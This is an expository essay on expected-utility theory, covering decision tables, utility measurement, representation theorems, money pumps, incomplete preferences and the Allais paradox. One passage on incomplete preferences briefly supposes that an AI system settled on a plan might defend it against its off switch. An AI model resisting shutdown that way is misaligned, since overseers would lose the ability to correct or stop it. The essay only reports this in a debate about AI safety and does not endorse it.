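# Rational agents as expected-utility maximisers, and what limited computation changes

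## States, acts, outcomes and expected utility

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choice will lead to. The agent is usually a person, but it may be a firm, a government or a machine. According to expected-utility theory, the orthodox view, a rational agent gives each possible result a number for how strongly it prefers that result, multiplies the number by the result's probability, adds up the products for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. The idea dates from the eighteenth century, but Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, derived it from conditions on an agent's preferences. It has since spread through economics, philosophy and artificial intelligence. Giocoli, in *From Wald to Savage*, describes the rational agent of neoclassical economics as someone who maximises subjective expected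 utility and revises her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the probability rule for learning from evidence.

The theory is about how agents should choose. In many real situations it doesn't predict how people actually choose, but that doesn't settle whether they would do better to follow it.

### The decision table

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a stock example in which someone setting out on a long walk must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Her two possible acts are taking it and leaving it. The relevant states of the world are rain and no rain, which she can't control. Each combination of act and state leads to an outcome, and each outcome has a utility, a number that represents how strongly she prefers it.

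| | It rains (probability 0.6) | It does not rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

The expected utility of an act A is the sum of the utilities along its row, each multiplied by the probability of its column:

EU(A) = P(s₁) × U(A, s₁) + P(s₂) × U(A, s₂) + …

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has one of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

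The sum makes sense only if exactly one of the states obtains and no state rules out any of the acts. An act is then a row of the table, a function that assigns an outcome to each state. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972) gives this definition in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage considers the objection that the cook may not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, and so may not know which outcome belongs in which cell. He answers by splitting each of the two states according to whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. Each cell in the resulting four-state table has a definite outcome, because the cook's uncertainty about what an act would lead to is now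 treated as uncertainty about which state obtains.

Outcomes must be described with the same care. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, imagines choosing whether to live on a boat for a year and draws up a table with two states, a seaworthy boat and an unseaworthy one. She then calls the table hopelessly underspecified, because she also cares whether she will have enough money. The philosopher James Joyce's rule is that the description of an outcome should include any circumstance that would make the agent like it more or less. Following this rule fully produces an enormous table, which Savage called a "grand world" problem. Real agents use smaller tables, which Joyce thinks is rational to the extent that they have good reason to believe the full table would favour the same act.

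### What the utility numbers mean

The utilities 5, 0 and 10 are only partly arbitrary, because more than their order matters. Suppose they were 4, 2 and 8 instead. Walking dry without the umbrella is still best, carrying it is second and getting wet is worst. But taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4, while leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. If utilities represented only the order of her preferences, both sets of numbers would describe the same person but give her contradictory advice, so they must describe two different people.

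The two walkers differ in the size of the gaps between their utilities. For the first, carrying the umbrella is 5 units better than getting wet and 5 worse than walking dry without it. For the second, it is only 2 better than getting wet and 4 worse than walking dry without it, so the umbrella is a greater nuisance relative to a soaking. To maximise expected utility, the first walker should carry the umbrella when the chance of rain is above one half, and the second only when it is above two thirds. At a chance of 0.6, only the first should carry it.

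Utility resembles temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where the zero and the size of a degree are conventions but the comparison of one interval with another is not. It needs more structure than the Mohs scale of hardness, which only ranks minerals by which scratches which, but less than length, where ratios such as "twice as long" are meaningful. Utilities can be rescaled only by replacing U with xU + y, where x is greater than zero. For example, multiplying the first walker's utilities by 3 and adding 7 turns them into 22, 7 and 37. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 22 and leaving it 19, so the advice is still to take it, as it would be after any such rescaling.

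Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure the gaps between utilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, with the odds varied until she is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. In the same test, the first walker is indifferent between the umbrella and an even chance of walking free or getting wet, while the second would trade the umbrella for a one-third chance of walking free. The test assumes that people rank lotteries by expected utility, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for preference state when an agent's rankings have that form.

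Because the zero and unit of a utility scale are conventions, an outcome has no absolute amount of utility, and one person's utilities cannot be compared with another's. Two people may make all the same choices between the holidays, and between lotteries over them, even if one finds the destinations to range from terrible to wonderful and the other from bad to quite bad.

### Money and utility

The classic argument for distinguishing utility from money comes from Bernoulli (1954), *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, the English translation of a Latin paper of 1738. A very poor man obtains a lottery ticket that will pay 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. Its average payout is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish to refuse to buy it at that price. The odds and sums are the same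 for both men, but the sums matter to them to different degrees.

Bernoulli proposed that a small gain usually adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, so one ducat adds half as much utility for someone twice as rich. Adding up these increments gives a logarithmic curve, which rises more slowly as wealth grows. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. On Bernoulli's curve, a man who owns 100 ducats should value the ticket at about 1,320 ducats, and a man who owns 100,000 should value it at about 9,540, so both the sale and the purchase are sensible.

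The curve also explains why insurance can benefit both the buyer and the insurer. A Petersburg merchant is expecting a cargo worth 10,000 rubles by a route on which five ships in a hundred are lost. The average loss is 500 rubles, and the premium is 800. Bernoulli calculated that the merchant should buy the insurance if his other wealth is less than about 5,043 rubles, and that an insurer should offer it only if he has at least 14,243.

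The logarithm is a generalisation about human wants, and Bernoulli knew it had exceptions. A rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom may value that gain more than a poorer free man would. Expected-utility theory allows utility to rise in a straight line with wealth. Modern decision theorists mostly treat utility as a measure of whatever the agent prefers, so someone who prefers the ticket to 9,000 ducats makes no mistake in keeping it.

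### Where the probabilities come from

The 0.6 in the umbrella table is usually interpreted as a degree of belief, meaning how confident the walker is that it will rain. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead worked with objective chances, like those of a fair lottery, and some theorists prefer the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. Objective chances are rarely available, however. A mountaineer may have good weather statistics for the region but must still judge how far they apply to the day of the climb.

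People's choices reveal their degrees of belief as well as their utilities. Suppose someone can choose between receiving a prize if a coin lands heads and receiving the same prize if it lands tails. If she strictly prefers the first option, she presumably thinks heads is more likely, provided the prize is worth the same to her either way. Savage used this observation to define what it is to believe one thing more strongly than another.

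When evidence arrives, the agent conditions on it by replacing her old probability for each state with her old probability for that state given the evidence. Suppose the walker checks the sky at breakfast, and it is clear before 30 per cent of rainy walks and 80 per cent of dry ones. The probability of a clear sky followed by rain is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and that of a clear sky followed by a dry walk is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If she sees a clear sky, her probability of rain should therefore fall from 0.6 to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.32) = 0.36. With her original utilities, leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 6.4, compared with 5 for taking it.

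Carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather, but many acts do affect the states that matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who does not study because he reasons that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He forgets that studying makes passing more likely. The expected-utility formula therefore has to use the probability of each state given the act.

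Theorists disagree about what "given the act" means, and Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, divides them. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would take both. Evidential decision theorists treat the act as evidence about the prediction, so they consider the million very probable given that they take only the closed box, and therefore take only that box. Causal decision theorists reply that the choice cannot change what is already in the box, so they give the million the same probability whichever act they choose, and take both boxes.

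### Choosing over time

Most agents make many choices and observe some of what happens between them. Savage treated the whole sequence as one decision. "Break the egg into the bowl" then covers several acts, such as breaking it in and having toast if the omelet is spoiled, or breaking it in and taking the family out to breakfast if the omelet is spoiled. The agent chooses once, at the start, and what it chooses is a plan for every contingency, called a policy.

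The walker who looks at the sky has four policies. Always taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and always leaving it has an expected utility of 4. Taking it unless the sky is clear gives 5.7, because the sky is clear half the time, when leaving the umbrella is worth 6.4, and taking it is worth 5 the rest of the time. Taking it only when the sky is clear gives 3.3. Looking at the sky is therefore worth 0.7 to her, the difference between the best policy and the best fixed act.

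The same idea applies when an agent acts many times, though it needs more notation. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), a recent statement of the general framework, defines a history as the alternating record of the agent's actions and what it observed after each. A policy gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every history. An environment gives the probabilities of the next observation for every history and next action. Together, the policy and environment determine the probability of every possible history.

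It remains to say what the agent is trying to achieve. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, attach a utility to the entire course of events that the agent's behaviour brings about. The designer is typically unsure which environment the agent will face, so the value of a policy π is an average over the possible environments E, weighted by their probabilities:

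V(π) = p(E₁) × V(π, E₁) + p(E₂) × V(π, E₂) + …

Here V(π, E) is the utility of what happens when the agent follows π in E, or the expected utility if E involves chance. A perfectly rational agent is one whose policy has the highest V of all possible policies. This is the same calculation as in the umbrella example, with policies as rows and environments as columns.

A policy can have the highest average reward across environments without being the best one in any given environment. An extreme case is AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by Marcus Hutter. It assigns some probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, and more to the simpler ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under those probabilities, although another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

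A best policy does not always exist. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from sums of reward to utility functions on whole histories, and gives an example in which an agent may press a button once, at a time t of its choosing, and receives 1 − 1/t for doing so. The agent should press at some point, but it would always receive more by pressing one step later. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future can make only a vanishing difference to the total.

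Histories soon become unmanageably long, so much of the theory uses a simpler model, the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some condition, which the agent can see. The agent acts, and the probabilities of the next condition depend only on the present condition and the action. (The literature also calls these conditions "states", but unlike the states in the umbrella table, they depend partly on the agent's earlier actions.) Each step usually brings a reward, and the agent's utility is some total of the rewards. Backgammon against an opponent with fixed habits is close to this, because the board and the dice show everything that matters and a player can forget the earlier moves.

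Poker is different because the other players' hands are hidden. In a partially observed Markov decision process, the agent receives only a noisy or incomplete signal of the world's condition, so its past actions and observations matter again. The agent can compress this history into a belief, which assigns a probability to each condition the world might be in. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) describes a two-step update in which the agent first works out how its last action is likely to have changed the world, then applies Bayes's rule to its new observation. If the agent's model is wrong, its belief can be wrong too. In Levine's example, a delivery drone sets a pizza down on a highway because its map marks the highway as the customer's address.

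### What the standard does not require

Expected utility is calculated from the agent's own beliefs, so a rational agent need not know how things will turn out, and a rational choice can still end badly. In an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, a man crosses an empty street in Paris to greet a friend, and a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner at 33,000 feet crushes him. He was not irrational to cross, because rationality depends on expected performance, not actual performance. But not knowing about a danger doesn't always make an act rational. A man who steps into a busy road without looking may not know that a truck is coming, but his choice is irrational because crossing blind has a low expected utility and he could have looked first.

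Expected utility theory does not restrict an agent's ends, so a rational agent need not be selfish. Savage counted the well-being of others and the will of God among the things an outcome might involve, and a person who would rather die than let his child die can still maximise expected utility. Thoma concludes that anyone who thinks some ends are irrational in themselves must regard the theory as at best an incomplete account of practical rationality.

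The agent does not need to do any arithmetic either. Thoma separates two uses of the theory: judging whether an act was rational, and guiding the agent who has to choose. An act can be rational even if the agent never thought about probabilities. If most people calculate poorly and do better with simple rules, the theory might be a sound test of acts but a bad guide to choosing them. *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. If it scores a point for every clean square at every moment, and squares once clean stay clean, no other agent has a higher expected score, even though this one represents neither utilities nor probabilities. If it also loses a point for every move, the same machine is irrational, because it keeps moving between two clean squares. Whether behaviour is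 rational depends on what it achieves given the utilities, the environment and the information available. Russell and Subramanian accordingly treat the utility function as external to the agent, which may or may not represent it.

The definition specifies which act is best but not how to find it. For the vacuum cleaner, someone worked out the answer in advance, but in general the agent must do this itself. Because choosing takes computation and computation takes time, Russell and Subramanian conclude that no program can make an agent perfectly rational outside trivial environments. Savage had already seen this difficulty for people. He thought it "utterly ridiculous" to choose one policy for the rest of one's life, covering every detail and every possible state of the world, and believed that planning even a picnic or a game of chess this way was beyond human power. People instead isolate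 a problem small enough to treat in full. Savage could give no general rule for choosing that problem and suspected that the choice depends on judgement and experience.

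## Consistent preferences as a reason to maximise expected utility

The definition of expected utility doesn't explain why anyone should rank acts by it rather than by their worst or most likely outcome. Some theorists treat the rule as a basic principle, and others argue that following it gives the best results over many repetitions. The most influential defence starts from conditions on preferences that look far weaker than the rule, such as not preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Representation theorems prove that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of such conditions ranks options exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would.

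### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one entry. Write L ≽ M if the agent likes L at least as much as M. She strictly prefers L if L ≽ M but not M ≽ L, and she is indifferent if both hold. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in its entry on rivals to the theory, the axioms are:

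- Completeness: for any lotteries L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between M and a lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise.
- Independence: take any lottery N and any probability p above zero. Then L ≽ M exactly when the agent likes "L with probability p, otherwise N" at least as much as "M with probability p, otherwise N".

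Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u such that L ≽ M exactly when L's expected utility is at least as high as M's. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The proof is short when there are finitely many outcomes. Completeness and transitivity let the agent rank them from a best, b, to a worst, w. (If she is indifferent between b and w, she is indifferent between everything, and any constant function will do.) Continuity implies that for each outcome x there is a probability u(x) such that she is indifferent between x for certain and a lottery that yields b with probability u(x) and w otherwise. This probability is unique because two such lotteries differ only in a slice of probability where one yields b and the other yields w, so independence makes her prefer the one with the greater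 chance of b.

Now take any lottery and replace each outcome in it with its matching lottery between b and w. By independence she doesn't mind, because each replacement swaps one part of the lottery for something she likes equally and leaves the rest alone. After all the replacements, the only possible results are b and w, and the chance of b is

p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

This is the expected utility of the original lottery. Since she prefers a greater chance of b, she prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

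Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. An even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam is then worth the same to her as a 3/8 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. She should therefore trade that even chance for a lottery with a 2/5 chance of Cardiff and a 3/5 chance of Amsterdam.

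The replacement step assumes that she cares only about the overall probability of each outcome, not about how many draws it takes to reach it. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this as a further axiom, Reduction. A gambler who enjoys suspense might well violate it by preferring more draws.

### Deriving the probabilities too

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Savage derived them from preferences between acts, counting one event as more likely than another if the agent would rather bet on it. Preferences that obey his axioms determine a unique probability for every event, as well as a utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. His counterpart of the independence axiom is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcomes whenever some event does not occur, a preference between them should depend only on their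 outcomes when it does.

This is a stronger result, but it requires an agent to have preferences over a vast range of acts, many of which nobody could perform. Savage assumed that every outcome has a constant act, which yields that outcome in every state. He also assumed that for any two acts and any event, there is a mixed act that matches one of them if the event occurs and the other if it doesn't. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes objected that no act could bring everyone total bliss in every state, including those in which a meteor wipes out the human race.

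Describing outcomes carefully makes the problem worse. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bathing suit is worth more at the beach than at the tennis courts, so the outcome has to be "I bring a bathing suit to the beach". But the constant act for that outcome produces it in every state, including the one where everyone has gone to play tennis. Later theorists weakened Savage's assumptions, but Joyce argues that their theories still require implausibly many acts.

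Richard Jeffrey, drawing on a theorem of the mathematician Ethan Bolker, avoided the problem by dropping the separate lists of acts, states and outcomes. He attached preferences, probabilities and utilities all to propositions, and defined a proposition's utility as how welcome the news of its truth would be. The proposition "either a or b" then replaces a lottery between a and b, and it is always possible if a and b are. However, several pairs of probability and utility functions may represent the same preferences, and these pairs can differ on which of two propositions is more likely. Joyce restored uniqueness by adding judgements of comparative likelihood that don't come from preferences.

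### Being representable as a maximiser

The philosopher Lyle Zynda set out how a theorem of this kind is supposed to support the rule. The argument has three premises: that the axioms are requirements of rationality, that anyone who obeys them can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser, and that anyone who can be so represented really has the beliefs and utilities the representation assigns. It follows that someone who doesn't prefer acts with higher expected utility has irrational preferences.

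The premise about representability is a theorem, so one can object only to the preferences it requires. Savage's version, for example, requires preferences between impossible acts. The usual reply is to use Jeffrey's version, which does not require them.

It is much more doubtful that an agent who can be represented as having certain beliefs and utilities actually has them. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, observe that a cash machine can be represented as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic without being one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, a perfect maximiser, swaps his beliefs and utilities for Moriarty's but keeps his old preferences. The theorem would still assign him his old beliefs and utilities, which he no longer has.

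However, many different sets of numbers fit the same preferences. Suppose p is the probability function that the theorem assigns to someone, and replace each value of p with 1/(1 − p) − 2. A probability of 0 becomes −1, one half becomes 0, and 0.9 becomes 8. These new values are not probabilities, but they keep the same order, and someone who combined them with her utilities by a suitably different rule would make the same choices. Zynda responds that only what all the representations share is real. On this view, it would be a fact that she thinks rain more likely than snow, but not that she thinks it twice as likely.

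Others reply that having certain beliefs and utilities is the same thing as having the corresponding preferences. Meacham and Weisberg answer with a dilemma. If this claim is about beliefs and desires as people ordinarily understand them, it is an empirical claim about agents who obey every axiom, and there is no evidence for it because real people don't obey them all. For example, many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. If the claim is true by definition, then everyone who has beliefs and utilities in the defined sense already maximises expected utility, and there is no point in telling them to do so.

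One could settle for the weaker conclusion that people should act as if they maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg think this abandons what the argument was meant to establish. Suppose Jones wants nothing more than to drink the whisky in front of him, but pours it down the sink. He may still be acting as if he maximised expected utility with puritanical tastes, so the weaker conclusion gives no grounds for criticising him. They add that this conclusion adds hardly anything to the premise that people should obey the axioms. That seems right, but it matters less to theorists who regard utility as only a measure of preference, because their case always rested on the axioms.

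### Money pumps

The standard way to defend an axiom is to show that someone who breaks it would pay for something she could have kept for free. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the example of someone who can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

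Suppose she has the cup with one lump. An exploiter offers her the three-lump cup in exchange, and she accepts. He then offers her the two-lump cup for the three-lump cup, and she accepts again. Finally, he offers to return the one-lump cup for the two-lump cup and a penny. If she prefers one lump to two even slightly, she should be willing to pay some small sum for it, so she accepts a third time. She now has the cup she started with and a penny less, and he can repeat the trades.

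This only works if she treats each offer as if it were the last. If she knows about all three, she can foresee accepting the third, so accepting the second would leave her with one lump minus a penny. She prefers three lumps to that, so she would refuse the second offer. The first offer is then a choice between one lump and three. She takes the three lumps, turns down the second offer and pays nothing.

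Gustafsson's repaired version asks for the money first. She again has the one-lump cup, and the exploiter makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

1. She keeps the one-lump cup and pays a penny.
2. She swaps it for two lumps.
3. She swaps it for three lumps.

If she refuses all three offers, she keeps her cup for free. But she would accept the third, because she prefers three lumps to one. Refusing the second would therefore leave her with three lumps, so she would accept it, because she prefers two. Refusing the first would then leave her with two lumps, and she would rather pay a penny for one. Because she looks ahead, she accepts the first offer and pays the penny immediately.

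An earlier repair, in which the exploiter repeats any offer she refuses, worked only if she trusted her own future choices even after she had made an irrational one. Here that assumption is unnecessary because each choice that her reasoning recommends ends the game. If her preferences would stay the same when a small bonus was added to every option, the exploiter can take more than a million dollars from her in a longer version.

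Gustafsson uses the pump to expose a defect in her preferences, not to claim that such exploiters are common. It succeeds in a case as trivial as sugar, but it is less obvious that every cycle is a defect. Warren Quinn imagined a man attached to a machine with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Each step up gives him $10,000 and an imperceptible increase in pain, and he can never turn the dial back. Each step seems reasonable, yet at 1,000 the agony may be so great that no sum would make up for it. The money pump shows how badly he will end up, which he already knows, but he still has no reason to stop at one setting rather than the next.

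### Options that an agent can't compare

Many people have no preference between a career in the military and a career as a priest. If they were indifferent, a slightly higher military salary should make them prefer the military, but many would remain undecided. Their preferences violate completeness, which requires an agent to either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them.

A person can pick one of two careers without thinking it at least as good as the other, so having to choose doesn't remove a gap in their preferences. Expected utility is still useful when there are gaps. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that, if the other conditions hold, at least one utility function, and usually many, will agree with all the strict preferences an agent does have. The agent can follow these functions wherever they all agree, but no single one of them represents the agent.

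Whether gaps are irrational matters for the larger argument because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences. For continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) uses the example of someone who has a gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, which a dollar either way won't close. She has the egg and may swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. If she makes both swaps, she loses a dollar for nothing. But her preferences don't force her to make both, and an exploiter who tries this may end up with an egg in place of an album.

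Gustafsson tries to turn this into a pump that she can't escape. He argues that the first swap must be the irrational one. Once she has the album, she can no longer get the free egg, so it should not affect her choice, just as other sunk costs should not. She should therefore be cautious and keep the egg. He then constructs a longer series of choices designed to make even a cautious agent pay. The whole argument assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get.

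Thornley rejects this assumption. The agent can adopt a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. If she has given up the egg, she won't later accept the egg minus a dollar. This policy protects her from every money pump for completeness. Thornley also shows that it never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she thinks ahead.

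The proof is by contradiction. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. She likes B less than A, so under the policy she must take C, but she likes C less than B. By transitivity she also likes C less than A, so both options are worse than the one she turned down. If she had thought ahead, she would have kept A.

So the dispute is about whether an option that is no longer available can still be a reason to choose one way rather than another. Gustafsson's comparison with sunk costs is strong when considering the past would lead someone to choose against her present preferences. In Thornley's cases it wouldn't, because her present preferences don't settle the choice. She has to settle it somehow, and it is hard to see why she may toss a coin but not take her own history into account.

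Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* formally develops and defends a rule of this kind for choosing between whole plans. It distinguishes agents whose preferences can't force them into a sure loss from agents who never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. In the comments, a critic objected that an agent who picks a plan and sticks to it will behave from then on as if its preferences were complete. The reply was that its choices still won't reveal a complete ranking, since an agent offered A, a slightly better A+, and an incomparable B may take B today and A+ tomorrow. That seems right about the agent's preferences, but the critic cared about behaviour. The discussion was about AI systems that should not interfere with their own off switch, and a system that has settled on a plan might defend it even if it once found many other plans acceptable.

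*Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that a plausible theory for agents with gaps must violate transitivity if it accepts that one shouldn't prefer option A to option B when B never does worse than A. If so, such agents can't easily satisfy the transitivity that Thornley's proof assumes.

### The Allais paradox and attitudes to risk

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described choices that seem sensible to most people but break independence. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows.

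| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Most people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, because it guarantees a million. They also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, because a 10 per cent chance of five million looks better than an 11 per cent chance of one million. No utilities can justify both choices. Gamble 1 has a higher expected utility than gamble 2 only if

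0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u(nothing)

and gamble 4 beats gamble 3 only if the inequality runs the other way. The table shows why. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble one takes, and without that column the two pairs are identical.

Savage concluded that the popular choices are irrational. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks they are reasonable, and that expected-utility theory fails to distinguish two reasons for avoiding risk. Someone to whom each extra dollar matters less will turn down an even bet. So will a miser who values every dollar equally but cares a great deal about his guaranteed minimum. The theory has to explain both refusals by a utility curve that flattens as wealth increases.

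That explanation has strange consequences for large bets. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that a maximiser who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich she was, must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum.

Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends a rule with a third ingredient, a function r for how much weight the agent gives to the better possibilities. List an act's outcomes from worst to best. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

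u(x₁) + r(P₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P₃) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

where P₂ is the chance of getting x₂ or better, P₃ the chance of getting x₃ or better, and so on. The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of its probability. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's example of a cautious agent, Rhoda, has r(p) = p², so an even chance of 100 units or nothing is worth only 25 to her.

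Rhoda can have Allais's preferences. Suppose nothing has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1 and $5 million has utility 2. Gamble 1 is worth 1 to her and gamble 2 is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, so she chooses gamble 1, the sure $1 million. Gamble 3 is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and gamble 4 is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so she chooses gamble 4, the 10% chance of $5 million. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose gambles 2 and 4.

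Giving up independence has drawbacks. Agents like Rhoda may turn down free information, and critics argue that they will make plans and then want to abandon them. Rachael Briggs adds that they can't simplify a decision by valuing its parts separately. Richard Pettigrew argues that Rhoda's valuations are poor estimates. If two opposite bets on a fair coin each pay 100 or nothing, a maximiser values each at 50, and her squared errors total 5,000 however the coin lands. Rhoda values each at 25, and her squared errors total 6,250. Buchak replies that Pettigrew has shown only that Rhoda's estimates are worse in every state, not that she will choose an act that is worse in every state.

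A related puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg challenges Savage's derivation of probabilities. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which by Savage's definition means they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which means they think black is more likely. They seem to be avoiding unknown odds, and no single probability function can represent these preferences.

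### Redescribing the outcomes

Many defenders of expected utility reply that the Allais table leaves out regret. Someone who gets nothing from gamble 2 will regret giving up a certain million, while someone who gets nothing from gamble 4 was never offered one. If these are different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and the popular choices no longer conflict with the theory.

Regret can't fully explain the chooser's preference for the sure million. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supposes that the draw takes place after her death and that the money goes to her children, who never learn of the choice. She might still prefer the sure million. The textbook therefore includes the risk in the description of the outcome, which becomes getting nothing after taking a risk she could have avoided.

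In an example by Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either of them. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", the toss can't have a higher expected utility than both alternatives. But she cares about fairness, and it would be absurd to call that irrational.

If outcomes can be redescribed freely, any apparent violation of the axioms can be explained away. Even the coffee drinker could say that she dislikes paying for a cup she could have kept for free, and count that as a separate outcome. To prevent this, John Broome allows a distinction between two outcomes only if they differ in a way that justifies preferring one to the other. Gustafsson similarly treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. Either rule gives the axioms some content again. But then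 we can't tell whether someone has broken an axiom without first knowing what it is reasonable to care about, and the axioms were supposed to be neutral about that.

Buchak objects that if outcomes are fine-grained enough and nothing else constrains their utilities, we can attribute any probability function to the agent. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* accepts that no behaviour on its own contradicts the theory, but replies that the same is true of many respectable scientific theories. We can still test the theory when we have independent evidence about what people want, as we do for players in a world chess championship.

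Redescribing the outcomes creates a more serious problem, according to the textbook. To measure the mother's utilities by von Neumann's method, we would have to offer her a lottery between "Abbie gets the treat, and not by chance" and "Ben gets the treat, and not by chance". This lottery is impossible because whoever won it would get the treat by chance. Redescription therefore makes the mother's preferences consistent with the rule of maximising expected utility, but undermines the theorem meant to justify that rule. Jeffrey's version of the theorem may avoid this problem, since it needs only propositions, not lotteries.

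### Whether competition favours maximisers

Levine argues that competition may, over time, favour agents that look like maximisers, even if nobody designed them that way, because agents with cyclic preferences are vulnerable to money pumps. Such an agent will pay to trade its way around the cycle and end up poorer. Levine adds that reinforcement learning, the main method for training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward and so builds in an explicit objective.

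The strength of this pressure depends on how often agents meet someone able and willing to exploit them. Gustafsson's arguments don't establish how often this happens, since they need only possible cases. Competition of this kind also eliminates only agents that lose, and *On Money Pumps* shows that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency conditions and still be invulnerable to money pumps. Thornley criticises writers on AI safety for citing "coherence theorems" according to which any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey are not about such choices. The complete class theorem, which these writers also cite, is about them, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

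Exact maximisation also requires unlimited computing power, which Levine considers a serious drawback of the expected-utility account. An agent that makes a quick, approximate choice may do better than a competitor that is still calculating.

Even if competition produces agents that look like maximisers, their behaviour may not reveal what they are maximising. Levine points out that the same behaviour is compatible with many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. A man who carries an umbrella every day may hate getting wet, or he may not mind it much but think rain is almost certain.

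## Expected value, long-run average and growth over time

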